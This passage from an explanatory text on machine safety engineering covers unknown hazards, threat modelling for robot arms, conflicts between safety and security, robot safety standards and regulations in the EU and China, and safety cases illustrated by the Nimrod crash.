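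A triggering condition is a circumstance that exposes such a weakness, such as low sun behind a traffic light. The roll of reflective foil in the warehouse would also count if the standard covered robot arms. Developers sort driving situations by whether they know about them and whether the car handles them safely. They reduce the known dangerous situations by improving the car or restricting where it drives, and use analysis, simulation and road tests to look for unknown ones. They can release the car once they have good evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, and they keep watching for new triggering conditions afterwards.

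Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised a method that can estimate how often unknown situations will occur, even though nobody can list them. If a fleet of test cars records 100,000 encounters with obstacles, and 50 kinds of obstacle appear exactly once, then about 50 in 100,000 future encounters, or one in 2,000, will involve a kind the fleet has not encountered before. The method doesn't estimate how many of these will be dangerous. The estimate also holds only while the cars drive in similar places, so a company that expands to a snowy city has to start counting again.

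### Why attacks have no stable rate

The messages between a robot's computers usually carry a checksum, a number calculated from the rest of the message, so the receiver can reject messages damaged by electrical noise. A 32-bit checksum lets through about one randomly damaged message in 4.3 billion. If noise damages ten messages a second, the robot accepts a damaged one about every 14 years. But the formula is public and uses no secret key, so an attacker can calculate the right checksum for any false command and send a thousand such commands a second.

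The attacker can also choose when the arm jolts. If a worker is within the arm's reach 1 percent of the time, at most about one random jolt in 100 can hit her, but an attacker watching through the robot's camera can wait until she is within reach.

Identical robots make this worse. Suppose each robot in a fleet of 1,000 stops at random once a year and takes an hour to restart. On average, about 0.1 robots are down at any time, and five at once would be extremely rare. But an intruder who finds one flaw in their shared software can stop all 1,000 at once.

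Past attacks are also a poor guide to future ones, because their frequency depends on what attackers know and want at the time. A robot may go five years without an attack and then suffer hundreds in the week after somebody publishes a working attack tool.

### Capability and access instead of frequency

Security engineers therefore use threat modelling, in which they ask who could attack a machine, what access and skill an attack would require, and how much harm it could do. Part of a threat model for the warehouse arm might look like this:

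| Attacker | Access needed | Skill needed | Worst likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor | A place in the camera's view | Very little | One arm misreads a scene |
| Former contractor | A password nobody cancelled | Knowledge of the site | Arms at one site ignore people |
| Intruder on the office network | A route to the controller | Moderate, or little with a published tool | Live control of several arms |
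| Employee of the manufacturer | The key that signs updates | High | Every arm of that model acts wrongly |

Teams often score these factors. ISO/SAE 21434, a security standard for road vehicles, describes one method that considers the time an attack takes, the attacker's expertise and knowledge of the product, the equipment, and the window of opportunity. The scores can change suddenly. Once Andreas Makris published the Bluetooth keys for Unitree's robots, anyone could copy them instead of having to extract them. Teams therefore need to revise their threat models whenever such details come out.

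The scores are informed judgements, and nobody can check them against 200,000 hours of operation, as they could with a gearbox. A team may also leave out an attacker it hasn't thought of. This is a reason to combine threat modelling with STPA, which Leveson and Thomas recommend for security as well as safety. The arm is dangerous if it moves while someone is reaching in, whether the cause is a hidden worker, a bug or an intruder. A limit that works in all three cases doesn't require the team to guess who might attack.

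In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most focused on physical safety and paid less attention to cybersecurity.

### When safety and security conflict

According to Leveson and Thomas, anti-theft devices in rental cars once stopped a ferry service in Washington State until tow trucks arrived. A local rental company had fitted its cars with devices that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. The ferries' movement triggered the devices, so nobody could drive the cars off. The devices had detected movement correctly, but their designers hadn't considered that a parked car can travel by boat.

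Safety and security also conflict during rescues. If a robot arm has pinned someone, coworkers need to release its brakes immediately, without looking for a password. A vandal could then use the release too, but that is usually the better risk to accept, provided that releasing the brakes can't drop a heavy load on anyone.

Updates are harder. Suppose a newly published flaw lets anyone on a factory's network control its robot arms, and the manufacturer has a patch that takes an hour to install but six weeks to retest and certify. Installing it immediately could introduce a bug into a machine that lifts 100 kilograms beside people. Waiting leaves the arms open to attack for six weeks. If the arms can work offline, the factory should disconnect them until the tests are finished. If they can't, stopping them may be the only safe choice, though it would be expensive.

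Manufacturers can face this dilemma less often by running the safety functions on a separate processor. Engineers can then patch the networked computer without changing the certified software, although they still have to show that a bad patch can't affect the safety functions.

### Current standards and laws

The main rules differ a lot in which machines and which failures they cover.

| Rule | Machines | Status | Failures covered |
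|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots, away from the public | Published February 2025 | Hardware failures, lockups, faults in safety functions; attacks only where they affect safety |
| ISO/CD 25785-1 | Balancing robots in industry | Committee draft | All significant hazards, including loss of balance |
| ISO 21448 | Road vehicles | Published 2022 | Errors and surprises without a fault |
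| EU Machinery Regulation | Most machinery sold in the EU, but not ordinary road vehicles | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Errors, lockups, bugs, corruption and takeover, where they create a hazard; some limits on learned behaviour |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Most products with software sold in the EU, but not type-approved cars | Reporting since 11 September 2026; main duties from 11 December 2027 | Corruption and takeover, and the flaws that allow them |

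ISO's standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Part 1 of ISO 10218 covers the robot, and part 2 (ISO, 2025) covers its installation. The new edition of part 1 adds cybersecurity requirements and a section on restart interlocks, the kind of protection missing from the forklift that killed the dock coordinator. But part 2 excludes forklifts, medical robots, consumer products and any place open to the public, and it doesn't cover the hazards of mobility when an arm is mounted on a moving platform.

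Factories already use humanoid robots, but existing standards don't fully cover them. According to a proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of mobility, and the standard for service robots doesn't cover industrial sites. The new draft from ISO applies to robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It excludes homes and other non-industrial settings. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, so the standard should be ready around mid-2028.

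China is moving faster, and its first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) reports that they suggest a top speed of 0.5 metres a second near people. They also call for a success rate of at least 90 percent when one arm grasps a rigid object. A robot could easily meet the safety constraint on speed without meeting the reliability requirement on grasping, or the reverse. Stan's *Humanoid robot ethics standard* (2026) reports that the industry ministry (MIIT) proposed nine mandatory standards on 2 December 2026, on subjects including electrical and mechanical safety, cryptography and data recording. These are still plans, with comments open until 9 December, according to MIIT's *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026).

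The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), makes both safety and security legal requirements. Its section on control systems requires that faults in hardware or software logic not create hazards and that the system withstand reasonably foreseeable attacks. A machine that learns must stay within its defined task and movement space. The section on protection against corruption requires manufacturers to protect critical software and data from accidental or deliberate changes. The machine must also collect evidence of changes to that software or its settings, which would help investigators in a case like the fired contractor's.

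According to iTeh's summary of the regulation, a substantial digital modification that affects safety requires a new conformity assessment. A modification is substantial only if the manufacturer didn't plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. Most security patches from the manufacturer, including urgent ones, should therefore not need a new assessment, although the manufacturer still has to check.

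The EU has meanwhile loosened a different set of rules for AI in machinery. Ståhl and Romani (2026) explain in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that a package of amendments removed machinery and its AI safety components from the part of the AI Act that applies directly to high-risk systems. The European Commission has until August 2028 to move the AI safeguards into the Machinery Regulation. Writing from a trade union perspective, they give the example of a forklift whose AI braking fails to recognise a worker and leaves no record of why. Their worry about the gap is reasonable, though the Machinery Regulation's own requirements on control systems will still apply from January 2027.

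Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that learns of a flaw attackers are actively exploiting, or of a severe security incident, must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a flaw, or within a month of the notification for an incident. A flaw that only researchers have used doesn't trigger these deadlines. The Shark vacuum flaw has no known criminal use, so it probably wouldn't have triggered them even if the duty had applied in July.

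### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a machine is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. For the warehouse arm, the main claim might be that it won't seriously injure a worker clearing a jam. That claim depends on narrower ones, for example that the arm detects anyone within two metres, stops before reaching them and also stops if the detector fails, and that no outsider can change these settings. Each needs its own evidence, such as braking measurements, failure rates, an STPA or a threat model.

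Writing the argument down makes weak steps easier to find. If the evidence for the detection claim is 10,000 tests with workers in plain view, a reviewer can ask what happens when a tote hides a worker.

A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case, finished the year before, had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as mere documentation. They had left about 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified.

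Leveson has made a related criticism of safety cases, that people asked to argue that a machine is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She prefers analysts to look for ways it could be dangerous. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and call them "risk cases". His approach seems better than abandoning safety cases, because a company without a written argument can make the same mistakes with less chance that anyone will notice. But the reviewer should be independent and have the job of finding flaws in the argument.

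Some arithmetic shows why that job is worth paying for. Suppose a safety case concludes that the arm will seriously injure someone once in a million years of operation. Suppose there is also a 1 percent chance that the argument contains a serious mistake and the true figure is once in 1,000 years. The expected rate is then

0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

or about once in 91,000 years, 11 times the calculated rate. Halving the rate in the original calculation would barely change this result, while halving the chance of a mistake would nearly halve it.
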